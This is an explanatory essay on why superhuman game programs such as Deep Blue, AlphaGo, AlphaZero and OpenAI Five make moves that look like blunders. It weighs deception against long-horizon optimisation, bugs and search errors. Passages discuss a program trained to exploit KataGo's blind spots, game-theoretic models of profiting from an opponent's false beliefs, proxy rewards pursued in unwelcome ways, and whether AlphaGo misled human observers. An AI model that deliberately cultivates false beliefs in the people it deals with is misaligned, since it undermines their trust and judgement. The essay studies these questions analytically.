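# Unusual Moves by Game-Playing AI: Deception or Long-Horizon Optimisation?

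## Why does a strange move by a strong program need interpreting?

Programs that play chess, Go, poker and similar games better than any human sometimes choose moves that experts take for blunders. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was losing the first game of its rematch with the world champion Garry Kasparov when it made a rook move that hastened its defeat. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, attributed the move to a bug when Foo (2014) interviewed him for *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the Korean champion Lee Sedol that is now famous as Move 37. DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. Players later admired it. No master would have recommended either move, and the audience could not tell from the moves themselves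 that one came from a malfunction and the other would help to win the game.

A game program outputs a move and perhaps an estimate of its chances of winning, but not the explanation a human player could give afterwards, so people have to work out what the move was for. Michael Redmond, the highest-ranked Go player from the Western world, spent months studying games that AlphaGo had played against itself. In Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans*, he describes how hard it is to "attach stories" to the moves, and he suspects that a few of them may be mistakes.

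When a strange move wins, the program may have been playing for a result that spectators could not yet see, or it may have been misleading its opponent. To compare these explanations, we need to know what such a program computes.

### What the program computes

A program chooses its moves by a policy, a rule that gives for each position either one move or a probability for each possible move. "Rock, paper and scissors with a chance of one third each" is a complete policy for that game. The program learns or calculates its policy with a view to reward, a number that the game returns after an action. In chess and Go, as Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, explains, programmers commonly set the reward at +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and also at 0 for every position before the end. The return is the total reward from now until the game is over, with later rewards sometimes counting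 for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a win that comes twenty steps later counts for 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, of its full value. For chess and Go, Plaat sets γ to 1, so a win a hundred moves away counts as much as a win on the next move. Under these rules, losing a queen does not itself reduce the program's reward, and it matters only as far as it changes the likely result.

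The value function is the program's estimate of the return from a position. If the program expects to win 80 of 100 games from a position and lose the other 20, the position's value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Most strong programs combine such estimates with tree search. The current position is the root of the tree, each legal move is a branch, and each finished game is a leaf with a known result. Plaat counts about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position and about 250 in a typical Go position, so looking four moves ahead in Go already means about four billion sequences. No program can follow every sequence to the end of the game, so it searches part of the way and uses the value function to estimate the result from there. In AlphaGo, Google DeepMind used one neural network to propose moves and another to predict the winner. When an expert calls a move strange, the expert's estimate therefore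 disagrees with the program's, and either may be the better one.

How a program passes results back up the tree depends on what it assumes about its opponent. Classically, it assumes the opponent will make the best reply. Suppose a player can choose move A or move B. After A, the opponent has one reply that wins the game and one that loses it; after B, every reply leads to a draw. The minimax value of a move is the result it secures against the best reply, so A is worth −1 (a loss), B is worth 0 (a draw), and the player should choose B. In practice, a program searches to a limited depth and approximates these values. *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* (2026) notes that play improves as the evaluation gets closer to the exact minimax value.

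Many programs learn their policy and value function by self-play, in which they play against copies or earlier versions of themselves and shift probability towards the moves that led to wins. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game in this way. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Its only reward was for winning or losing, with none for individual moves, so it learned all its habits, including any odd ones, from the final results of games.

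Chess and Go are games of perfect information, because both players see the whole position. In games of imperfect information, part of it is hidden, like the cards in poker or the identity of the enemy's pieces in Stratego, a board game in which two armies move face down. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that with perfect information, a player should simply choose the move that leads to the position with the highest value. In Stratego, the value of a bold advance also depends on how often the same player would have advanced like that with a weak piece, because that determines how much the opponent can infer from the move. To interpret the advance, we therefore need to know what the player would have done with other pieces.

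That is why good play under imperfect information usually involves chance. In the children's game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A player who favours one side can be exploited. If both choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, a situation game theorists call an equilibrium. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) recounts John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof that every zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss) has optimal strategies, though these may involve choosing at random. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) gives an example from Fog of War chess, a variant in which each player sees only part of the board. In one opening position, White gains almost a full pawn on average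 by usually making a certain knight move and occasionally a certain queen move instead. A spectator who sees the queen move sees only one random choice, which may look odd even if the policy behind it is sound.

### Five explanations for one strange move

The move may pay off later, which is the usual explanation of Move 37. Go is well suited to such moves because a stone stays where it is and can influence the board until the end of the game, often many moves beyond what any search can cover.

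A strange move may work because of what the opponent believes. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a game in which the program DeepNash chased an enemy piece with an unidentified Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if it were the 10, the strongest. The opponent brought up a Spy, the piece that can capture a 10, and lost it to the Scout. The chase made sense only because the opponent took the Scout for a 10.

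The move may also work only if the opponent errs. In the example above, move A loses to the right reply, but it scores more on average than the safe draw against a player who misses that reply more than half the time. The program need not have caused the error, since the opponent may already have had the weakness. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) describes a program trained solely to find such weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It learned to get KataGo to build large ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then to capture them.

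A program's goal may not be to win, or not only to win. Some designers want a program to be an enjoyable opponent rather than a crushing one. *Minibal* (2026) is an example of this work, and a program built for balanced games has reason to pass over its strongest move. Designers can also change the goal by accident. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers add intermediate rewards to make a game easier to learn, which replaces the true objective with a stand-in that a program may pursue in unwelcome ways.

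Finally, the move may be an error. The crudest kind is a bug, like Deep Blue's. A program can also work as designed and still misjudge a position. Kierulf argues in *Wishful Thinking* that AlphaGo did this in the one game it lost to Lee Sedol.

More than one of these can be true of the same move. For example, the attack on KataGo succeeds many moves after it begins, and it also depends on KataGo making a mistake.

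### Why "deception or long-horizon optimisation" is not a clean choice

Long-horizon optimisation means choosing actions for their effect on rewards that arrive many moves later. It describes how the program selected a move, while deception, whatever its exact definition, describes how the move affects the opponent. A move can therefore involve both. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists long-term planning among the abilities that make deception possible.

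If a chess or Go program is rewarded only at the end of the game and the discount factor γ is 1, it chooses every move, dull or strange, for its effect on a distant result. The same is true of a bluff learned from wins and losses alone. Describing a strange move as "long-horizon optimisation" is therefore accurate, but it rules out little beyond a malfunction.

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study cases where both descriptions apply. Their everyday example is the pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money and then plays well. Each missed shot misleads the victim, and each is also an investment. In their model the opponent treats a player's past moves as a guide to the next one, and always picks the reply that would have done best against the record so far. One of their games looks like this, with 10 in place of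 a payoff that they allow to be as large as one likes (the program's payoff comes first, the opponent's second):

| | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Program plays X | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Program plays Y | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |

Y gives the program a higher payoff than X whatever the opponent does, so X looks like a blunder to anyone who watches a single round. But a program that always plays Y will always meet L and get 1 per round, while a program that alternates X and Y gets 10 in every second round, or 5 on average. Each X makes the record of past moves favour R, and the program then switches to Y. (Ahmadi and colleagues make the opponent's payoff for L against Y very slightly more than 1, so that the record favours L again after each Y.) Both interpretations of the strange move are correct, because X is a sacrifice for a later reward and the opponent who answers it with R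 has formed a false expectation.

Even so, the program gains little from the false expectation. Suppose it announced in advance that it would play X at random in 51 rounds out of 100. The opponent's best reply would still be R, and the program would collect 10 in each of the other 49 rounds, an average of 4.9 per round. Alternating in secret earns it only 0.1 more per round than announcing its strategy.

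In another of their games, a version of matching pennies, the opponent wins 1 from the program by matching its choice, loses 1 by failing to match, and may sit out a round for a negligible gain. The program can't earn anything by announcing a mixture of the two choices, because the opponent can match the more likely one or sit out. If the program instead alternates between the choices against the same record-keeping opponent, it earns 1 in about every second round for as long as the game lasts. All of that gain comes from the opponent's mistaken belief about what the program will do next.

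The two games suggest narrowing the question to whether a strange move's advantage depends on the opponent being misled. A move that is best by its exact minimax value has no such dependence, because that value already assumes the opponent's best reply. If Move 37 was such a move, its strength did not depend on Lee Sedol's surprise. Hidden information makes the question harder, because an opponent can be wrong about more than one thing. A Stratego player might know exactly how often DeepNash chases with a Scout and still be mistaken about which piece is chasing now.

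## How does playing for a distant result produce moves that look like mistakes?

Suppose a player can give up 3 points now and collect 10 points k moves later. Anyone who counts points will see only the loss until the 10 arrive, which may take most of the game if k is large. Whether a program makes this exchange depends on its discount factor γ. The exchange pays if

10γᵏ > 3, or γᵏ > 0.3.

k can be at most 11 when γ is 0.9, and at most 119 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 1, the delay makes no difference, so the program should give up the 3 points for a gain at any distance, as long as it can predict the gain.

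For that, it needs the value function. The value V of a position s satisfies

V(s) = average of [r + γV(s′)],

where r is the reward for the next move, s′ is the position that follows, and the average runs over the moves that the players might choose. Suppose a player in position C wins on the next move, for a reward of 1. Position B leads to C, and position A leads to B. With γ at 0.9, C is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 and A is worth 0.81. With γ at 1, all three are worth 1. An untrained program has none of these values. It can learn C's value first, because games from C end immediately, then B's from C's, and A's from B's. After that, a program in position A doesn't have to search as far as the win. It looks one move ahead, finds that B has a high value, and moves there. So a program can choose a move for its effect a hundred moves later without working out what will happen in between, although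 some networks may do that as well.

This only works if some early games reach a decisive end. In Generals.io, the online strategy game from the previous section, a player wins by capturing the opponent's base, and in the full game the bases start at least 17 steps apart. A program that moves at random almost never finds the enemy base from that distance. Straka and colleagues therefore started training with the bases 2 to 6 cells apart, so that the program practised endings first. They moved the bases further apart in stages, whenever the program could win at least 60% of its games against a random player.

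### OpenAI Five and the price of waiting

OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that the AI company OpenAI trained by self-play for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" fight over a map for about 45 minutes. It chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 in a game, so even a γ that looks close to 1 can make it short-sighted. During one training run, as OpenAI (2018) reported, its engineers raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. That lengthened the half-life of a reward, the delay at which it counts for half, from 46 seconds to five minutes. The step length confirms both figures, and the same arithmetic shows how long the program could wait for 10 points in exchange for 3:

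| Discount factor | Half-life of a reward | Longest wait for 10 points at a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps (0.9 seconds) | 11 steps (1.5 seconds) |
| 0.99 | 69 steps (9 seconds) | 119 steps (16 seconds) |
| 0.998 | 346 steps (46 seconds) | 601 steps (80 seconds) |
| 0.9997 | 2,310 steps (5 minutes) | 4,012 steps (9 minutes) |

A high discount factor permits patience but doesn't guarantee that the program learns anything from such distant rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests this, measuring patience by the horizon, which is the step length divided by 1 − γ, or about 1.4 times the half-life. The researchers took a skilled version of the program with a horizon of 180 seconds, continued its training with various horizons, and played each result against the original. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes,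 though the gains shrank towards the end. Longer horizons would not have helped unless the program was learning something from effects that were minutes away.

OpenAI Five often passed up gold to group its heroes and attack towers, which gave it control of the map later. It also repeatedly abandoned its own "safe lane", one of the paths along which the teams fight, to take control of the enemy's. This looks like neglect to a casual player. Professionals had adopted the same tactic a few years earlier, and the commentator Blitz told OpenAI that he had played for eight years before a professional team explained it to him.

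These sacrifices directly reduced OpenAI Five's reward, unlike a chess program's loss of its queen. Its designers had included gold, kills and other intermediate achievements in the reward, so the 3-for-10 exchange describes its situation almost literally. The 2019 paper acknowledges that some of its style may therefore come from the weights the designers chose. OpenAI Five was also less patient than human players in some ways. It used items and slow-recharging abilities more readily, while humans tend to save them for a better opportunity.

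OpenAI also trained a one-against-one version that was rewarded only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly and reached the level of semi-professional players, but it did not match the best version trained with intermediate rewards. At least in this simpler game, rewarding only the final result was enough to teach good play.

### Winning chance against winning margin

Programs that play only to win have another reason to make moves that look bad. A Go program usually receives +1 for a win by half a point and +1 for a win by fifty. Suppose one move gives an 85% chance of winning by 20 points, another gives a 97% chance of winning by one point, and the player who fails to win loses by one point in either case. The average rewards are

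0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 and 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94,

so the program picks the second move. But the average margins are

0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 1 = 16.85 and 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 1 = 0.94,

and a spectator who counts territory sees the program throw away about 16 points.

Once such a program is far ahead, nearly all its sensible moves win, and it has no reason to choose the most efficient one. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) documents this for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. The player was a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learns a game entirely from self-play. AlphaZero's training minimises

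(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it, so the first term rewards accurate forecasts. The second term trains the network's move probabilities p to match the probabilities π that the search produced, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. None of these terms depends on how soon a win comes. In one position AlphaZero could have won by completing its chain, but it played elsewhere and left the win for its next turn. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, commentators called one of its moves "slack", and the paper suggests the same explanation for that move.

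A discount factor slightly below 1 would discourage this dawdling, because at 0.99 a win now is worth 1 and a win on the next turn 0.99. But a win 200 moves away would be worth only 0.13, which would penalise the long-term plans that make these programs strong. DeepMind gave AlphaZero no such incentive in chess. In its commentary on a clearly winning position with a tempting check available, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) notes that the program is optimised only for the end result.

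A program that is losing behaves differently. If it earns −1 whether it loses by half a point or by thirty, it risks nothing by making a wild attempt to turn the game around. To test this, researchers need to know what correct play would be. Nobody knows this for a full 19×19 Go board, but solutions for a 7×7 board have been published. *Paradox of AlphaZero* (Dou, Ma et al., 2020) compared AlphaZero-type programs with optimal play on that board, defined as winning by as much, or losing by as little, as possible. It concluded that pursuing win rate makes optimal play harder to find.

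*Exposing AlphaGo(Zero)'s Weaknesses* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2021), by two members of the team, describes an experiment that isolates the cause. Nguyen and Nguyen took a 20-move optimal sequence by the Go professional Li Zhe, removed the last three moves, and let programs finish the game. They trained two programs, varying only the komi, the points White receives as compensation for moving second. With correct play, Black wins narrowly at a komi of 8.5, and White does at 9.5. In both cases the losing side "overplayed" and invaded territory where it could not survive against correct replies. They then had the program trained at 8.5 play Black against the program trained at 9.5. Each program evaluated its own position as winning, and the two reproduced the optimal sequence.

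Changing the komi by one point, with the same stones on the board, turned reckless play into optimal play. The experiment was a small student project built on one known sequence, but the crossed match makes it hard to blame the overplay on ignorance of the position. In a follow-up, *Measuring the Strength of AlphaGo(Zero)*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Bolding found that their program could play optimally on a 5×5 board, but on 7×7 it strayed further from the optimal lines as a game went on.

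By the standard the program was trained on, dropping points is a mistake only if it changes who wins. But programs trained this way can also lose games they could have won. In the game of Chomp, players take turns biting pieces out of a rectangular chocolate bar, and whoever has to eat the poisoned corner loses. The game has no winning margin, and a computer can work out the correct moves exactly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero's moves with the correct ones. On square boards of 9×9 and 10×10, in the games examined, AlphaZero found the correct move whenever it had a winning one. On a 9×10 board it agreed with the solution 60.9% of the time, and on 10×11 47.4%, and it typically went wrong at the first opportunity. A spectator without the solution could not have told these blunders from the harmless slack moves in Hex.

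### Move 37

AlphaGo's Move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. The opponent gets territory along the edge, and the player who presses gets influence over the centre, which may become territory much later. The farther the shoulder hit is from the edge, the more territory the player concedes. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers, explains that Go players learn from an early age to play the shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line.

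Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls that players were so shocked that they suspected the human operator of putting the stone in the wrong place. His colleague Marc Lanctot was watching from DeepMind's London office, where Lucas Baker, also of DeepMind, was explaining the moves. Baker paused, then said he would not expect to see such a move in a human game. Lanctot remembers that the group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan was or could be. Although they had helped to build the program, they had no better way than anyone else of knowing the purpose of its move.

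Accounts of the move usually cite a probability of one in ten thousand. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 a few months before, explains on Google Arts & Culture that this was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a player would select the move. The estimate came from the network that proposes moves, which DeepMind had first trained to predict the moves in human games. The figure therefore measures how unusual the move would be for a human, not how likely it was to win or how likely AlphaGo was to play it.

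AlphaGo's search used this probability only as a starting point. At each step it tried the move with the highest sum Q + u. Q is the average result that the search has found so far after that move, and u is a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + N),

where P is the network's probability for the move and N is how many times the search has already tried it. Compare an ordinary move with a P of 0.4 and Move 37 with a P of 0.0001. At first the ordinary move's bonus is 4,000 times as large. After the search has tried it 3,999 times, its bonus has shrunk to 0.4/4,000, or 0.0001, the same as the bonus of a Move 37 that the search has not yet tried. So a long enough search gives even a very unlikely move a chance, and if the results are good, it keeps coming back. At the end AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

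*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) uses DeepMind's description of the program to explain where the good results came from. AlphaGo calculated Q from its value network, trained on self-play games, and from quick simulated games played to the end. The simulations imitated human moves, so Bailey infers that the shoulder hit's high estimate came from the value network. This is plausible, but it isn't based on a record of the calculation, and Bailey allows that the simulations may have favoured the move too. Bailey also argues that the move wasn't inevitable, because training and search both involve chance. A second AlphaGo trained in the same way might never have learned the value of such moves, and even the same AlphaGo might not have tried this one during the game.

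Lee Sedol took about 15 minutes to reply to Move 37. On the same Google page, Hassabis calls it the critical move that helped AlphaGo to win the game, and Silver says it formed a pattern in the centre that ended up winning. KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, rates Move 37 as good but about equal to several other moves, and its estimate of who is winning barely changes when AlphaGo plays it. KataGo also rates Lee's reply as good. Move 37 seems to have been a sound move for the long term, and its soundness did not depend on confusing Lee, who answered it well.

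It no longer looks like a mistake either. Silver says that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. He says professionals now study and play these new sequences. AlphaGo's moves looked wrong partly because they broke a convention that has since changed.

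### A bishop for one pawn

Chess players had a similar shock in December 2017, when DeepMind published ten games that AlphaZero had won against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs. The chess writer Mackenzie (2017) studied three of them in *How AlphaZero Wins* and found that in each, AlphaZero gave up a piece for compensation that took at least another 15 or 20 moves to emerge fully.

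In the ninth game, material was level after 29 moves. AlphaZero, playing White, then captured a defended pawn with its bishop (30.Bxg6). After the exchanges that followed, it had given up a bishop for one pawn. Two moves later it offered another pawn (32.f5), which Stockfish, playing Black, could not take without losing. AlphaZero then pushed the pawn past Black's defences (34.f6) instead of opening a path to Black's king, as a human attacker would have been tempted to do. This kept the position closed and left Black's remaining bishop stuck behind its own pawns. AlphaZero then made two quiet retreats, first with its king and then with its rook, while still a piece behind.

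The compensation became visible at move 42. The queens were off the board, White had won a second pawn, and Black's bishop was still almost inactive. Mackenzie estimates the bishop was worth only about a pawn by then, which put White ahead. Stockfish resigned ten moves later.

Mackenzie gave the position before the sacrifice to Rybka, another conventional engine. Searching 16 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player), it rated the game exactly even. He then restarted it from the position 16 half-moves later, and it needed another 15 half-moves to give White an advantage of just 0.4 of a pawn. A conventional engine cannot take account of anything beyond the point where its search stops, a weakness that chess programmers call the horizon effect. Here, the reward for the sacrifice was about 31 half-moves away.

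AlphaZero found such moves while examining about 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million. It relies on its value network to judge a position without playing the game out. Mackenzie thought that it played random games to the end from each position, but readers corrected him below his post. If similar positions with a shut-in bishop had usually led to wins in self-play, the network could give them a high value, and AlphaZero could choose the sacrifice without calculating the moves that would justify it.

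The game is a good example of a sacrifice that worked without hiding anything. Stockfish had access to the whole position but misevaluated the bishop. The game does not prove that the sacrifice was the best move, however. DeepMind picked the ten games from 28 wins in a match of 100, so they show AlphaZero at its most impressive. Mackenzie also thinks that Stockfish's previous move was a mistake, and an advantage of 0.4 of a pawn is far from a forced win.

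### Boards that only look even

During AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that a program playing to maximise its chance of winning could systematically mislead people. Professionals who analysed the first two games thought that Lee had stood well for a long time and that AlphaGo took over late. Yudkowsky suspected that they had misread the board. AlphaGo was maximising its chance of winning rather than its lead in points, so it never built up the visible territory that people expect from a winning player. Lee may have been making small, unnoticed errors throughout, each of which slightly reduced his chances while the board still looked even.

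If that is right, AlphaGo's play gave Lee and the spectators a false impression. This may have helped the program, because a losing player should take risks to complicate the game before it is too late, but has little reason to do so if he thinks the game is level. This leaves open whether AlphaGo's play was deceptive.

Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo had probably not understated its lead deliberately. As far as he knew, the program had trained against itself and planned its moves as if it faced another AlphaGo. It had no representation of Lee or of how a human would see the board. A move whose only merit was looking harmless to humans would have gained nothing in training, because AlphaGo's opponent there evaluated positions the same way it did. AlphaGo would have chosen its moves by the same calculation even if Lee had been told his exact chances after every move, so the false impression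 was a side effect of its play and not the reason for it.

"Deception" seems a more useful term if it covers only cases in which the false impression has something to do with why the move was chosen. Someone who judges deception purely by its result could disagree, since Lee would have been just as wrong about the position whatever the reason for the move. But by that standard, any strong player deceives any weaker one who misjudges the board, Stockfish was deceived about its own bishop, and the word no longer distinguishes a bluff from a good move. Yudkowsky left room for deception in the narrower sense, because DeepMind might have adjusted the program to do well against humans in particular.

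He also argued that when a program is far stronger than any human and a human expert prefers a different move, it is sensible to conclude that the expert is wrong. He qualified this for AlphaGo within days, after it collapsed in the fourth game. He conceded that its games might have looked even because of a quirk of its search method, and that some of its moves that looked like mistakes really were mistakes. He kept the principle for chess, where programs had been far ahead of humans for years. The blunders in Chomp suggest a further limit, because a program's strength in one version of a game may not carry over to a slightly different board.

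### The same reward for a castle and a feint

In Go and chess, both players can see the whole board, so a false impression must come from bad judgement. Generals.io hides most of the map. Players see only their own cells, the cells next to them, and a public scoreboard of each side's total land and army size. Straka and colleagues' program earns reward only for the final result and uses a discount factor of 1. Its self-play games last about 730 turns on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, a win 730 turns away would count for less than a thousandth of its full value.

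An earlier program for the game used intermediate rewards, and its developers reported that without them, self-play settled into an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit. Straka and colleagues found that such rewards mostly speed up training. After 24 hours of training on one graphics processor, programs with intermediate rewards led by 150 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 70% against programs without them. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90 points. The final program used no intermediate rewards and trained on roughly ten times as much play. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during its two months on the public server and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games there.

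Some good moves in this game look bad at first. Capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces one unit every second turn, so it takes 80 to 100 turns to replace them. In the meantime the player has a smaller army, and the opponent can see the drop on the scoreboard. Straka and colleagues call this the clearest case of a long-term investment in the game, and the player has to wait until the opponent can't take advantage.

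They also describe feints, in which a player moves towards one flank to hide an attack on the other, or sends an army around the opponent through the unseen part of the map. This describes the game's strategy rather than their program's play, but a program that learns only from wins and losses could learn either kind of move in the same way. Both give something up now and raise the chance of a +1 hundreds of turns later. But the feint wastes its moves if the opponent isn't fooled, whereas the castle keeps producing units whatever the opponent believes.

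## When is a strange move an error, or aimed at another goal?

AlphaZero's bishop sacrifice looked like a mistake for a dozen moves before its benefit became clear. People attributed Deep Blue's rook move against Kasparov in 1997 to a deep reason, even though the move never turned out well.

### A random move in New York

By move 44 of the first game, Kasparov had two pawns side by side, each two squares from becoming a queen. Deep Blue moved a rook to the far end of the board (44...Rd1). Kasparov pushed one pawn another square, and Deep Blue's team resigned.

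Campbell told Foo that Deep Blue had been calculating the move that would prolong the game the most, but at the last second switched to a completely different one. He blames a bug that made it play at random. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu gives more detail in a book about the machine, which forum member BB+ quotes in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* According to Hsu, Deep Blue was going to give check with the same rook (44...Rf5). He adds that the same bug had already made a related program, Deep Blue Jr, lose a pawn in a training match. That earlier occurrence makes the bug easier to believe in.

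The bug did Deep Blue little harm, because its position was already lost. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, reprints grandmaster John Nunn's 1997 notes. In Nunn's analysis, the check followed by Kasparov's best reply prolongs the game by at least a dozen moves, but Kasparov gets a new queen on move 53.

If every move loses, every move has a minimax value of −1, so a program that searches far enough to find all the losses has no basis for choosing the slowest one. Someone who believes Deep Blue searched that far can therefore take the rook move as proof. The statistician Nate Silver, who interviewed Campbell for a book on prediction, thinks Kasparov drew a similar conclusion. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's own website, reports Silver's view that Kasparov took the move for "a sign of superior intelligence" and lost the second game as a result.

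Kasparov resigned that second game when he could have drawn it. Deep Blue had moved its king to the wrong square, allowing perpetual check from his queen. Campbell theorises that Kasparov missed the draw because he assumed the machine would never have allowed one.

Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov denies the rook move affected him. Greengard instead traced the trouble to a strong move in the second game. Kasparov had offered bait of a kind that computers usually took, and Deep Blue declined it. Nunn explains in his notes why that was impressive. Deep Blue could have won two pawns with its queen (36.Qb6), as most programs of the time would have done, but Kasparov would have had real counterplay. It exchanged pawns instead (36.axb5) and then used a bishop to block his one active plan (37.Be4). The Conversation also dates Kasparov's unease to this game, and attributes the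 strong move to code that IBM's programmers had rewritten after training with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

Some accounts confuse the two moves. Finley, writing for *Wired* in 2012, follows Campbell's story of the bug with a grandmaster's praise for a refined move that defended "while ahead". Deep Blue was losing when the bug occurred, so the grandmaster must have been praising a move from the second game.

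Greengard's version fits the play better, because the strong move and the missed draw came in the same game. But a beaten champion has reason to prefer losing to a brilliant move over losing to a bug. Boyd, of the University of Houston, thinks the rook move clearly affected Kasparov but doubts that anyone will ever fully understand how.

If Silver is right, a random move gave Kasparov a false impression and helped Deep Blue win the match. A deliberate psychological sacrifice would have looked the same to spectators. But a move caused by a malfunction isn't chosen for its effect on the opponent, or for any other effect.

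### AlphaGo's fourth game

AlphaGo won the first three games against Lee Sedol, but Lee's move 78 turned the fourth in his favour. AlphaGo then played several moves that made no sense to observers. Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, picks out moves 87 and 161. Both were threats that Lee could easily answer, and once he had, AlphaGo had lost points or used up options it might have needed later.

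These two moves lost points and also reduced AlphaGo's chance of winning, so unlike its slack moves, they didn't trade points for safety. Kierulf argues that AlphaGo's search overrated them. The average Q that guides the search includes results from replies that no good player would choose. AlphaGo could find the correct answer to each threat, but its search also tried continuations in which Lee played elsewhere and the threat worked, and those successes raised the average.

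Suppose that 5% of the search's attempts ignore the threat. With invented figures for the program's chance of winning, the calculation might look like this:

| | Quiet move | Threat, if answered | Threat, if ignored | Search's average for the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program is ahead | 80% | 78% | 98% | 79% |
| Program is behind | 10% | 8% | 88% | 12% |

When the program is ahead, the threat averages 0.95 × 78 + 0.05 × 98 = 79, so the program prefers the quiet move. When it is behind, the threat averages 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 88 = 12, so the program plays the threat and cuts its real chance from 10% to 8%. The search error is the same size in both rows, but an ignored threat gains far more for a player who is losing. That would explain how a program could play superbly for three games and then badly in the fourth.

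A longer search would spend a smaller share of its attempts on bad replies. In the second row, the program would stop preferring the threat once that share dropped below 2.5%. Rather than lengthen the search, Kierulf thinks the program should use the minimax value there instead of an average, because an opponent either answers a threat or doesn't. The threat would then be worth 78% or 8%, and the program would choose the quiet move in both cases.

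When SmartGo is losing, it instead assumes a more favourable komi, adjusting it until it has a good chance of winning. It then plays the sensible moves of a player who is ahead. It still loses by a few points against perfect play, but it is in a good position to win if the opponent makes a mistake. Kierulf doubts that this would help AlphaGo, because its value network was trained to predict who would win, not by how much.

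AlphaGo's moves look like the desperate trick of a human who plays a hopeless threat, usually hoping that the opponent will overlook it. The human has at least a rough estimate of how likely this opponent is to slip. The 5% in the example comes from the way the search samples replies, not from how often Lee Sedol misses an obvious threat, and would be the same against any opponent. So AlphaGo could play like this without any representation of Lee or any intention to trick him. Kierulf worked this out from outside DeepMind, and a record of the search might prove him wrong, but his account does explain why the bad moves began when AlphaGo started losing.

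### Confident errors in Nim

Go has not been solved on the full board, so calling a move an error means trusting an expert or a stronger program. In the children's game of Nim, anyone can work out the correct move. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find a winning move, write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. A column with an odd number of 1s gets a 1 and a column with an even number gets a 0. Mathematicians call the result the nim-sum. A player who can always leave a nim-sum of zero will win. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

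| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 |
| 3 | 0011 |
| 5 | 0101 |
| 5 | 0101 |
| 9 | 1001 |
| **Nim-sum** | **1011** |

The only move that makes every column even is to take 7 counters from the heap of 9, which leaves 2, or 0010.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, which the journal *Machine Learning* published in revised form in 2026, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The heaps started at 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. Because they knew the right answer everywhere, they could check how often the value network correctly predicted which player was winning:

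| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, as good as guessing |

With seven heaps, the policy network was also hardly better than chance at picking the right move. Yet all three programs improved against their own earlier versions during training, though the seven-heap program stopped improving after about 420 rounds. So a program can get better at beating its earlier versions while learning almost nothing about correct play. Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the usual starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in every position. A champion can play many positions badly if it is able to steer the game away from them.

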